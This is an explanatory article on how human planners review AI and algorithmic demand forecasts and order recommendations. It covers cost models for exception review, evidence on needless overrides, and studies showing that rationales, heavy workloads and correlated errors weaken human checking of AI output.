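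The students with the final say improved the model's orders in much the same way as the model had improved the formula's. They ordered more trousers than the model recommended when deliveries went missing, and fewer blazers in summer. So they noticed some of the things that the model could have noticed but missed, rather than contributing a completely different skill.

### Do people and the model do better together?

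A person and a model show complementarity when together they do better than the better of the two alone. For the whole group, Baek and colleagues define it as

group effect = average joint score − the larger of (average score of people alone, model's score)

"Alone" is used loosely here, because the students in that comparison had the formula's recommendation. The effect, calculated for each product and then averaged, was 0.050, a gain of about 10 percent.

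A higher group average does not prove that any player working with the model did better than both the player and the model would have done alone. Suppose a weak player scores 0.40 alone, a strong player scores 0.56, and the model scores 0.48. If the weak player copies the model and the strong player ignores it, they score 0.48 and 0.56, an average of 0.52. That is higher than the model's score and the players' average without it, which are both 0.48, but the weak player only matched the model and the strong player only matched their own score alone.

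The researchers therefore also define the effect for each person:

individual effect = joint score − the larger of (own score alone, model's score)

No student played the same product both with and without the model, so the study couldn't calculate the benefit for any one student. It could still calculate a minimum for the share of people who benefit. Suppose that for 70 percent of people, the better of their own score and the model's is at most 0.50, and that 70 percent of people score above 0.50 when they work with the model. These two groups add up to 140 percent, so at least 40 percent of people must be in both, and they scored higher working with the model than either they or the model did alone.

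The same reasoning works at any score t. Let A(t) be the share of people whose better score without collaboration is at most t, and B(t) the share whose joint score is at most t. Then

share who benefit ≥ the largest value of A(t) − B(t)

In the example, this is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The experiment gave these estimates:

| Product | Average individual effect (95% confidence interval) | Minimum share who benefit |
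|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% |

The average individual effect was clearly above zero only for swimwear. For the blazer it was slightly negative, even though an estimated 30 percent or more of students benefited. If both estimates are right, other students must have done worse than the better of their own judgment and the model's. The 30 percent minimum also doesn't distinguish small gains from large ones.

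The true minimum could also be lower than 30 percent, because each combination of product and arrangement had only about 20 students. The method takes the largest gap between two groups, and its result can't fall below zero, so random differences between small groups push the result upward.

The experiment supports giving a person the final say in a game like this one, but it is much less clear that the result carries over to a planner's job. The participants were students using one interface, and three products can't represent a company's range. Staff at a real warehouse would usually notice that a delivery had failed to arrive, and ordinary software could then stop counting it, leaving the planner with less to correct. The students also managed one product at a time, while a planner may be responsible for thousands.

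### Sixty corrections and 245 needless changes

Suppose a wholesaler's language model recommends 5,000 orders a month, and 2 percent of them, or 100, are seriously wrong. A planner reviews all 5,000. She catches 60 percent of the serious errors but also changes 5 percent of the sound orders, perhaps because a number looks odd beside the forecast.

Errors corrected = 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 60

Sound orders changed = 5,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 245

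The reviewer is 12 times as likely to change a wrong order as a sound one, which is quite good judgment. But there are 49 sound orders for every wrong one, so about 80 percent of her changes are unnecessary. She also misses 40 serious errors.

Whether this is worth doing depends on the costs. Let G be the average saving from correcting a serious error, H the average loss from changing a sound order, and c the cost of the planner's time for one review. Let p be the share of orders that are seriously wrong, d the share of those errors that she catches, and f the share of sound orders that she changes. The average gain from reviewing one order is

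gain = p × d × G − (1 − p) × f × H − c

If each correction saves 400, each needless change costs 40, and each three-minute review costs 2 (at 40 an hour), the 60 corrections save 24,000 a month. The 245 needless changes cost 9,800 and the planner's time for 5,000 reviews costs 10,000, which leaves a net gain of 4,200. If she caught only 30 percent of the errors, the review would lose 7,800 a month.

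Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the point at which a review starts to pay:

p* = (f × H + c) / (d × G + f × H) = (2 + 2) / (240 + 2) ≈ 1.7 percent

An order is worth reviewing if its chance of being seriously wrong is above 1.7 percent. The average order here, at 2 percent, is only just above that. A company can therefore gain a good deal by separating the riskier orders from the rest.

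### What a better filter changes

Exception review depends on a filter that does this. Suppose a weak filter flags 1,000 orders that include 40 of the 100 serious errors, and a strong filter flags 400 orders that include 80 of them. The planner reviews only the flagged orders, as well as she did before:

| | Review everything | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
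| Planner's time | 250 hours | 50 hours | 20 hours |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 24 | 48 |
| Sound orders changed | 245 | 48 | 16 |
| Serious errors that get through | 40 | 76 | 52 |
| Net gain | 4,200 | 5,680 | 17,760 |

The strong filter more than quadruples the net gain, even though the planner corrects fewer errors. It saves her time and prevents her from changing most sound orders.

When each correction saves 400, even the weak filter does slightly better than reviewing everything. If each correction saves 1,000, reviewing everything gains 40,200 and the weak filter only 20,080. The strong filter still does best, with 46,560. A filter that misses more than half of the errors is therefore risky for a company whose errors can stop a production line.

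The calculation assumes that the planner is equally careful with 400 orders and with 5,000. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which is about approving AI agents' actions in general, drops this assumption. In its model, software gives each action a risk score and sends the action to a person if the score reaches a threshold. The person becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many she has already handled.

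The same adjustment works for the wholesaler. If a long queue cuts the planner's catch rate from 60 to 30 percent, p* rises from 1.7 to 3.3 percent, and she should receive fewer, riskier orders. If a short queue raises her catch rate to 80 percent, she makes 64 corrections with the strong filter, more than the 60 she made when she reviewed everything.

The strong filter still leaves 20 serious errors among the 4,600 orders it doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) examines this problem in a simulation of US food aid, where AI flags cases that may contain payment errors. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when they also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review.

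Ordinary review protected less against poor work on flagged cases, because they got no second check. When reviewers corrected only 60 percent of flagged errors, down from 80 percent, 24 jurisdictions reached the target with the combined method.

The wholesaler could similarly have someone check a random sample of the unflagged orders. Counting only direct costs, this would lose money because only about 0.4 percent of those orders contain serious errors, but it would show how many the filter misses. A sample of 200 orders a month would contain about one serious error, so even a rough estimate would take many months.

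## When planners override forecasts they should leave alone

The planner who reviewed 5,000 orders in the invented example made about four needless changes for every useful one. Researchers have measured how often real planners make needless changes, mostly at companies that forecast with statistical or machine-learning software rather than language models. These studies show how people treat a computer's forecasts, but only some of their findings are likely to hold when the forecasts come from a language model.

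### Small changes and large ones

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies where planners adjusted the output of statistical software. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

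The size of a change probably matters because large changes are more often based on new information. A planner who cuts a forecast from 100 boxes to 40 has usually heard news, such as the loss of a customer. A planner who changes 100 to 104 probably hasn't, because news is rarely that precise. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) reports that about a third of the changes at these companies were below 10 percent, and that some forecasters changed more than 90 percent of their forecasts. A small change can't do much damage, but it still takes someone's time.

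In their 2025 analysis of six studies, Fildes and colleagues found that adjustments improved forecasts for only just over half of items. The analysis also confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes typically improved it, especially when they were large. It found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of knowledge the system lacked, which is the usual justification for adjustments. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand.

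Adjustments that improve only half of the forecasts can still lower the average error if the good changes are larger than the bad ones. This happened at one of the four companies, the British subsidiary of an American drug maker. Fildes and Goodwin studied about 3,000 of its forecasts from 2003 and 2004. Managers adjusted 62 percent of them in meetings, and only 51 percent of the adjusted forecasts got better. Yet the median percentage error fell from 17.3 to 14.3. The table gives the percentage reduction in mean absolute error (MAE) after adjustment. A minus sign means the forecasts got worse.

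| Size of the change | Forecasts that managers raised | Forecasts that managers lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | −10.6% | +3.4% |
| 10% to 50% | −2.8% | +25.1% |
| 50% to 100% | −9.9% | +69.5% |

Raising a forecast made it worse on average at every size, including the cases where managers more than doubled it. Cutting one by more than half removed over two-thirds of the error. (The exact percentages deserve some caution. The paper's breakdown contains 2,793 changes, while the same table counts only 2,034 adjusted forecasts.)

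### Why planners change sound forecasts

The drug company's managers started changing forecasts before the meetings. Their software drew a straight trend line through past sales, but they believed that a drug's sales follow a curve over its life. They shortened the sales history until the line fitted better, or dragged the line with a mouse until the forecast looked right. Nobody kept the original baseline forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin recreated them with similar software. The recreated forecasts had a median error of 14.8 percent, and the managers' versions were only slightly more accurate, with a median error of 14.5 percent.

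The forecasts then went to 17 monthly meetings, which took about 80 hours of managers' time in total. At a meeting about a medicine for people, managers looked for the cause of every rise and fall in the last three months. When someone asked why October had been low and November high, a colleague said the company always did better in November, then remembered that it hadn't the year before.

Much of this movement was probably random. Statistical software is designed to ignore it, but people tend to see patterns in it, and hindsight makes those patterns look predictable. Expertise can make this worse. Fildes and Goodwin observed that marketing managers found it hard to admit they couldn't explain a month's sales of their own product.

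A large error in the last forecast also prompts planners to override the next one, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2024) in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. Suppose monthly demand for the dishwasher tablets varies at random around 100 boxes, and last month it was 120. Nothing has changed, so 100 is still the best forecast. A planner who adds half of last month's miss forecasts 110. If she does this every month, her average squared error will be 25 percent higher than if she had left the forecast at 100, because each error will include half of the previous month's random movement as well as the current month's.

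The software sometimes misses something, such as a promotion, and the planner is right to step in. But at the drug company, these visible failures seem to have damaged trust in the forecasts for ordinary months, when nobody could have done better.

Optimism helps explain why upward changes do so badly. In *Effective forecasting for supply-chain planning*, an early report on the same research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) found that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news. Bad news may simply be more definite. When a customer leaves, the planner knows how much that customer used to buy, but a friendly meeting with a new customer may lead to any amount of sales or none.

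Even accurate information can mislead planners. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which forecasters received a baseline, the average sales increase from promotions, and details about the coming promotion. The details distracted them from the average. With the tablets, for example, two earlier displays had raised sales by 18 and 22 percent, but a planner might forecast a 40 percent increase because the supermarket's buyer sounded enthusiastic.

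Some changes serve personal interests, such as earning a sales bonus, and have little to do with expected demand. Choi and Forker, in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, suggest limiting the influence of people with such interests, or aligning their interests with the company's. One of their examples is selling on consignment, where the supplier earns nothing until the goods sell and so gains little from overstocking a shop.

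Meetings also reward people for contributing. At the drug company, product managers gained prestige by showing how well they knew their markets, and accepting every baseline would have given them little chance to do so. Nobody could easily check whether their contributions helped. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 44 percent of forecasters said they reviewed whether their changes made forecasts more accurate.

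One simple habit could produce many of these mistakes. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2025) summarizes three experiments on demand prediction by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own estimate and the system's:

final forecast = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × system's forecast

People give their own estimate about the same weight, w, whether or not they know something the system doesn't. Suppose a planner's w is 0.4. In an ordinary week, the system forecasts 100 boxes and she has a vague feeling that sales will reach 120, so she enters 108 and probably makes the forecast worse. In another week, the system again forecasts 100, but she knows of a promotion, missing from the system's data, that will bring demand to 150. She enters 120, which is much too low. Telling people which inputs the system used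 helped them see when their own knowledge mattered.

### Stronger reactions to errors from AI

If planners react to errors, their reaction may depend on who or what they think made the forecast. The case study by Fildes and Goodwin cites a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, in which people made larger changes to the same forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert.

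In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. People lowered forecasts from a system that had been forecasting too high and raised those from a system that had been forecasting too low. They made larger corrections when the errors came from a system labeled AI, even when its performance was the same. McKinley and colleagues attribute the larger corrections to disappointment, because people expect more from AI and are more surprised by its errors.

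But the system's performance mattered more than its label, and users made smaller adjustments as the system improved. This suggests that planners notice when a system gets better, which is encouraging for companies that replace an old one.

The researchers' summary of the study gives no effect sizes, so a company can't use it to judge whether the AI label would change a forecast of 100 boxes by one box or by twenty. It also doesn't report whether the stronger reactions made the final forecasts worse. If a system is forecasting 30 percent too high, a larger cut may be an improvement. The laboratory experiments are better evidence about the label than the retailer's data, because the retailer changed the system along with its name. The people in the study are described only as managers, and the summary doesn't specify who took part in the experiments or how the retailer's AI system worked.

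### The argument for abolishing overrides

In a January 2026 broadcast, Joannes Vermorel, the founder of the software company Lokad, argued that planners harm their company every time they override a demand forecast. He doesn't deny that planners know things the software can't, but he considers overrides a wasteful way to use that knowledge.

A correction to next week's forecast is useless a week later, and the software will repeat the same kind of error. People who understand a company's supply chain well are scarce, and Vermorel thinks they should spend their time improving the software. If a port closes, for example, one new line of code could replace thousands of separate overrides. Lokad says a company should be able to make such a change within an hour, and reports that in its own experience about one in ten of these changes becomes a lasting improvement.

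Vermorel also blames the companies that sell planning software. A program that once produced 500 forecasts, by month and product category, now produces 5,000, by week and subcategory. Someone has to review them all, so the customer buys more user licenses. Lokad sells the alternative, so its account of its competitors' motives warrants some suspicion.

The drug company's 80 hours of meetings strongly support the argument about time. Changing the software makes sense when one event affects thousands of items. It makes less sense for a supermarket display that affects one item for one week, because a line of code for that display would expire as quickly as an override. People can also misread random movements when they change the model. The drug company's managers did this when they shortened the sales history, which hardly improved their forecasts. A mistaken rule would also damage the forecast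 for every item it covers.

Planners may also stop using a system that they can't correct. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people online, who were not planners, to predict hourly bike rentals. Some participants could either use a machine-learning model's predictions unchanged, with an average error of 80 bikes, or do without them. Others had the same choice but could change each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, and they were more willing to use the model.

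When participants departed from the model's predictions, their forecasts were usually less accurate. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model overall, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Planners at work can't always refuse to use a system, though they can keep a private spreadsheet alongside it.

### Two experiments with auto parts

The best evidence on abolishing overrides comes from two field experiments with opposite results, both at American auto-parts retailers, where employees called merchants do the planner's job. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool lowered profit by 5.77 percent. The overrides raised profit on new products with growing sales but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

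In the other experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), a chain's algorithm used forecasts to set the stock of 17,476 items. Merchants could override the forecasts for only some of the items before the algorithm used them. Overrides raised profit by 4.92 percent on average. The work predates the spread of language models, since the journal issue closed to submissions a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

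The difference may be because the merchants in the later experiment changed only the forecast. The algorithm still balanced the cost of running short against the cost of holding too much, which people often get wrong. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, and the products or merchants may also have differed between experiments.

In both experiments, overrides helped with new products, which have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article about the earlier experiment, suggests that merchants could also use their knowledge to choose which products to stock. The algorithm could then use those choices when it divides the stock among the shops.

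The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues sets out how much a merchant has to know for overrides to make forecasts more accurate. Write ε for the error of the system's forecast (forecast minus demand) and η for the merchant's change. The error after the override is ε + η, and its variance is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The second term is never negative, so changing forecasts always adds some variation. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. For the overrides to reduce the variance, it has to outweigh the added variation:

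Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η)

The planner who adds half of last month's miss fails this test because her changes are unrelated to next month's random error. The covariance is zero, so she only adds variation. The merchants passed it. Their changes had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance with the errors of about −2,065, which reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,770. They raised forecasts by only 0.3 units on average, so they were using knowledge of particular items, not just correcting a system that was always too low.

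The condition also shows why small changes that hurt accuracy are such a bad sign. In terms of correlation, it becomes

Corr(ε, η) < −½ × (standard deviation of η) / (standard deviation of ε)

If the system's errors have a standard deviation of 20 boxes and the planner's changes have one of 10, the correlation between her changes and the errors must be below −0.25 to reduce the variation in those errors. If her changes have a standard deviation of only 2, the correlation only needs to be below −0.05. If a planner's small changes still add variation, they contain almost no useful information about the system's errors.

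### More profit without better average accuracy

Profit can rise even when forecasts are no more accurate on average, because an error costs more on some items than on others. Suppose the wholesaler earns 6 on each box of premium tablets and 1 on each box of basic tablets. If it runs 20 boxes short of each, it loses 20 × 6 + 20 × 1 = 140 in profit. If a planner overrides both forecasts and this cuts the premium shortage to 10 boxes but raises the basic shortage to 30, the average error is still 20 boxes, while the lost profit falls to 10 × 6 + 30 × 1 = 90.

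Something similar seems to have happened at the spare-parts chain. For its 16,955 established products, the mean squared error, scaled by the number of stores, was 2.26 without overrides and 2.25 with them. But overrides raised profit on the half of these products with the higher gross margin (units sold times profit per unit in the previous year) and had no clear effect on profit for the other half. The squared error fell for the higher-margin half and rose for the other, though chance could explain either change.

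Items from large suppliers also became more profitable without a statistically significant gain in accuracy. For new products, both profit and accuracy improved, with squared error falling from 5.98 to 2.35.

The top tenth of items accounted for 62 percent of the chain's gross margin and about 66 percent of the total profit gain from overrides. The top three tenths accounted for 107 percent of the total gain, because overrides lost money further down the list. The clearest losses were on items between the 20th and 40th percentiles.

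By these estimates, the chain could have banned overrides on the bottom 70 percent of items and earned slightly more, with far less work for its merchants. It could have drawn up the list in advance, since the ranking uses the previous year's sales. New products would have needed an exception because they may have had few sales that year.

The merchants overrode the forecast about as often for established products in the more profitable half (82 percent) as for those in the other half (79 percent).

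A complete ban on overrides would therefore have cost this chain money, contrary to Lokad's claim that every override does harm. But the experiment compared overrides with a system that nobody corrected, whereas Lokad proposes that merchants put the same knowledge into the software. That might have earned more than the overrides did, but no field experiment covered here has compared the two.

Besides profit, how far ahead a forecast looks and how uncertain it is can help decide which forecasts to leave alone. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 retail items. Human changes improved accuracy most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the forecast was short-term and uncertainty was high. When demand varies a lot from week to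 week, it is probably harder to tell a real change from a random one. A company that sends planners its most erratic items may therefore be sending them the forecasts they are least able to improve.

### When the system has read the promotion note

The causes of needless overrides lie mostly in people and companies, so they will probably remain when companies adopt language models. Sales bonuses, the wish to look useful in a meeting, and the tendency to see patterns in random sales don't depend on the forecasting method. A planner who wants a reason for low October sales can now ask a language model for one. The condition on the covariance applies to any forecast, and profit is concentrated in a few items however a company forecasts.

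The finding that large changes tend to help is much less likely to carry over. Those changes probably helped because planners knew about a promotion or a lost customer that the software's forecast didn't account for. A language model may already have raised the forecast based on a customer's e-mail about a promotion. If the planner then adds her usual increase for the same promotion, she counts it twice.

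A planner may still know things that nobody has written down, such as what a buyer told her on the phone this morning. Overrides based on that knowledge could be as valuable as before, but there should be fewer of them. If she kept giving her own estimate the same weight, she would do more harm than she did with the old software, because her changes would add as much variation but correct fewer errors. Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest it is worth testing whether showing her which messages the language model has used would help.

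Lowering a forecast has been safer than raising it, partly because people tend to be optimistic about sales. It is unclear whether this will remain true with language models. If a model's input includes a salesperson's hopeful e-mail, its forecast might be too optimistic as well, and downward overrides would become even more useful. If the model corrects for that optimism, some of those overrides would be unnecessary.

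People's reactions to the AI label also need new tests, because a language model's forecasts come with reasons. Fildes and Goodwin thought that the drug company's managers trusted their own beliefs partly because the statistical forecasts came without explanation. A written rationale might prevent some needless overrides. In the bike experiment, charts of how the model worked did not significantly increase people's willingness to use it, but those charts are very different from a written rationale about a particular supermarket.

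The closest test with a language model so far is a classroom game by Baek and colleagues, in which students who could change the model's orders earned more than the model did alone. But the students had no sales targets or colleagues to impress. A better test would let working planners override a language model's forecasts for a random selection of items, and record whether the reason for each override was already in the text the model received.

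## When planners accept recommendations they should change

Planners can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong number. This is harder to detect than a needless override, because a company's records look the same whether a planner checked an order or just approved it. Review can fail to catch a wrong number in four ways. The model's number can pull the planner's own estimate toward it. The planner can mistake a fluent rationale for evidence. A long queue can leave too little time for each item. The planner and the model can also rely on the same inaccurate source, so the planner's check repeats the model's error.

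### Averaging away what the planner knows

Suppose a language model forecasts that the wholesaler will sell 1,000 boxes of tablets next month. The planner has just heard by phone that a customer who buys 280 boxes a month has left, and nobody has recorded it yet. Her own estimate is 720. If she habitually gives her own estimate a weight of 30 percent, she enters

0.3 × 720 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 916

If demand is 720 boxes, her revised forecast is 196 too high. She knew the customer had left, which lowered demand by 280 boxes, but she cut the forecast by only 84, or 30 percent of the loss. In the log, the cut still looks like the result of a careful review.

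In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Their tendency to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34 percent. In the tablet example, the planner would start from 1,000 and subtract 280, without estimating a total herself. The manuscript dates from 2022, so these experiments can't show how people treat a recommendation that comes with a language model's rationale.

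The figure of 916 also assumes that the planner reached 720 before she saw the model's forecast. If she sees 1,000 first, she may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. She might then settle on 850 as her own estimate, and the same 30 percent weight would give 955.

People can also trust AI too little. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyzed ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both now old. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found that people respond too little to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overrate their own information. Telling planners only to trust the model less may therefore lead to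 more needless overrides, without stopping the planner with the lost customer from entering a number that is much too high.

### Rationales make wrong answers easier to accept

In several recent experiments, rationales mainly made people agree more with recommendations, even though a rationale gives the planner something to check and so ought to help her find errors.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people from an online panel. Participants read a short profile and predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

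The explanations did not change participants' accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. About 30 percent of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23 percent in the two groups that saw persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

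*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an early report on another experiment, describes how 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for a health competition. Some of them received GPT-4's recommendations, either alone or with a rationale. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version of the research was less favorable than the first title suggests. The recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding a rationale made people comply more often but did not improve decisions, partly because they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have kept. The researchers concluded that people were reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal themselves.

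Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured the gain and the loss separately. In 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If a is the share of advice that is right, the average effect is

4.3 × a − 4.6 × (1 − a)

The net effect of explanations is positive whenever the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. For a model that is right 98 percent of the time, explanations would add about 4.1 points, if the two effects stayed the same. But a company with such a model needs a planner mainly to catch the 2 percent of recommendations that are wrong, and explanations make her worse at that.

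In the closest experiment to demand forecasting, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then consult either their peers or ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The experiment tested only one forecast of one price, so the result depends heavily on how the shares moved, and a large rise would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate.

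A chatbot can even persuade people to make a plainly worse choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one better than the other in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. A planning system shouldn't be trying to persuade anyone, but a model that has misread a contract will still produce a fluent justification for the wrong order.

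No published experiment seems to have compared how working planners review a language model's forecasts, orders or purchases with and without its rationale. Planners know their products far better than an online participant knows a stranger's income, so they may resist a bad argument more easily. They also work under deadlines that a 20-minute experiment doesn't reproduce.

The kind of rationale probably matters a lot. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task from scratch. A planner can check a rationale like "October display: 106 sold, baseline 90" in a minute, but she has nothing to look up if it is "strong seasonal momentum supports a higher order".

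### Too little time and too few errors

A planner who has 40 hours a month to approve 5,000 orders has about 29 seconds for each. She can notice an extra zero in that time, but she can't open the customer's email, look up the last two promotions and find out whether the incoming goods have left port.

People are especially likely to skip independent checks like this under a heavy mental load. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this pattern in studies of automated support in aviation, medicine and the military. As a result, people follow wrong advice and miss problems that the system didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* describes both errors, and a planner who reviews only exceptions is exposed to both.

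A better model can weaken the review further. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that companies may have to pay more to motivate checking as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a planner earns a bonus for each error she finds, and a careful check catches every error but takes effort she values at 2. If 2 percent of orders are wrong, the bonus has to be at least 2 / 0.02 = 100 to make checking worth her while. If the model improves and only 0.2 percent are wrong, the bonus has to be at least 1,000. Most planners get no such bonus and rely on conscientiousness, which is hard to sustain when only one order in 500 is wrong.

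An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua supports the same conclusion. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a description of it by the business professor Ethan Mollick. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. By Mollick's account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. The result is more relevant to planners than most of this research because the participants were working professionals, though judging mathematical ability was not the recruiters' usual task.

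### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a salesperson e-mails that a supermarket will take 300 extra boxes in July. The deal then falls through, but nobody sends a correction. The language model raises the forecast based on the e-mail, and the planner finds the new number reasonable because she has read the same outdated message.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies correlation neglect, the mistake of treating an AI's agreement as independent confirmation and so counting the shared evidence twice.

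The damage is easiest to see with averages. Let the planner's and the model's forecast errors each have a standard deviation of s, and let r be the correlation between them. Neither forecast is too high or too low on average. The variance of the average forecast's error is (s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4, so its standard deviation is

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

With s = 100 boxes, averaging the two forecasts gives:

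| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 77 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 95 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second forecast hardly helps. A planner who believes the errors are independent will think she has cut the spread to 71 boxes. If the errors follow a bell curve and she wants a 95 percent chance of covering demand, she will hold 116 boxes of safety stock when she needs 156. Her chance of running short will then be about 11 percent instead of the 5 percent she intended.

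Close agreement makes this worse, because forecasts that share errors also resemble each other. The gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of s × √(2 × (1 − r)), which is 141 boxes when the errors are independent and 63 when their correlation is 0.8. So the pair that agrees more closely has the less accurate average. If the errors follow bell curves with equal spread, the gap on any particular item gives no information about how wrong the average is, so a planner who approves an item quickly because her number was close to the model's has learned much less than she thinks from the match.

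Bennouna shows in theory that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if she ignores the overlap between its information and her own. Trusting the AI too little can partly make up for this, because she then gives less weight to the evidence she has counted twice. Training planners to trust a good model fully could therefore make them less accurate if they read all the same e-mails as the model.

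The overlap between people's errors and a language model's varies a great deal. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with GPT-5's and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.22 for the results of 43 survey experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events. The 0.96 is doubtful because the people's average squared error on those questions was 0.51, about twice what they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time, so something may be wrong with the data. It is easier to believe that the correlation is positive. In a different task, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.23 between people's yes-or-no judgments and an AI's recommendations. That figure concerns judgments, not errors, but it does show that people don't always agree with the AI's recommendations. Nobody seems to have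 measured the overlap in errors for planners.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person who doesn't know the model's accuracy can still be sure of gaining from its forecasts. For bell-curve errors, the condition is

C < D × N

Here C is the largest plausible covariance between the planner's errors and the model's, D is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the outcome, and N is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. If N is 20 percent, C has to be less than a fifth of D. The limit is stricter for a better planner. If her N is 5 percent, C has to be less than a twentieth of D.

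Prompting the model to think differently mostly failed as a remedy. Only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. In that one, Byun and Wilder told the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments. The correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34, and the best guaranteed combination had a squared error about 6 percent below that of people's recalibrated forecasts, but the model's own forecasts got worse. A wholesaler might do better to give the planner information that the model lacks, such as what the largest customers say on a weekly call.

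### How people with AI compare with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of performance. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

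The loss came in tasks where people made decisions. The combination did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. Combinations also gained when the person was better than the AI alone, and lost when the AI was better. Approving a forecast or an order is a decision, and the model is often at least as good at it as the planner, so it often meets both conditions associated with a loss. The average doesn't show whether people lost performance by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting good advice.

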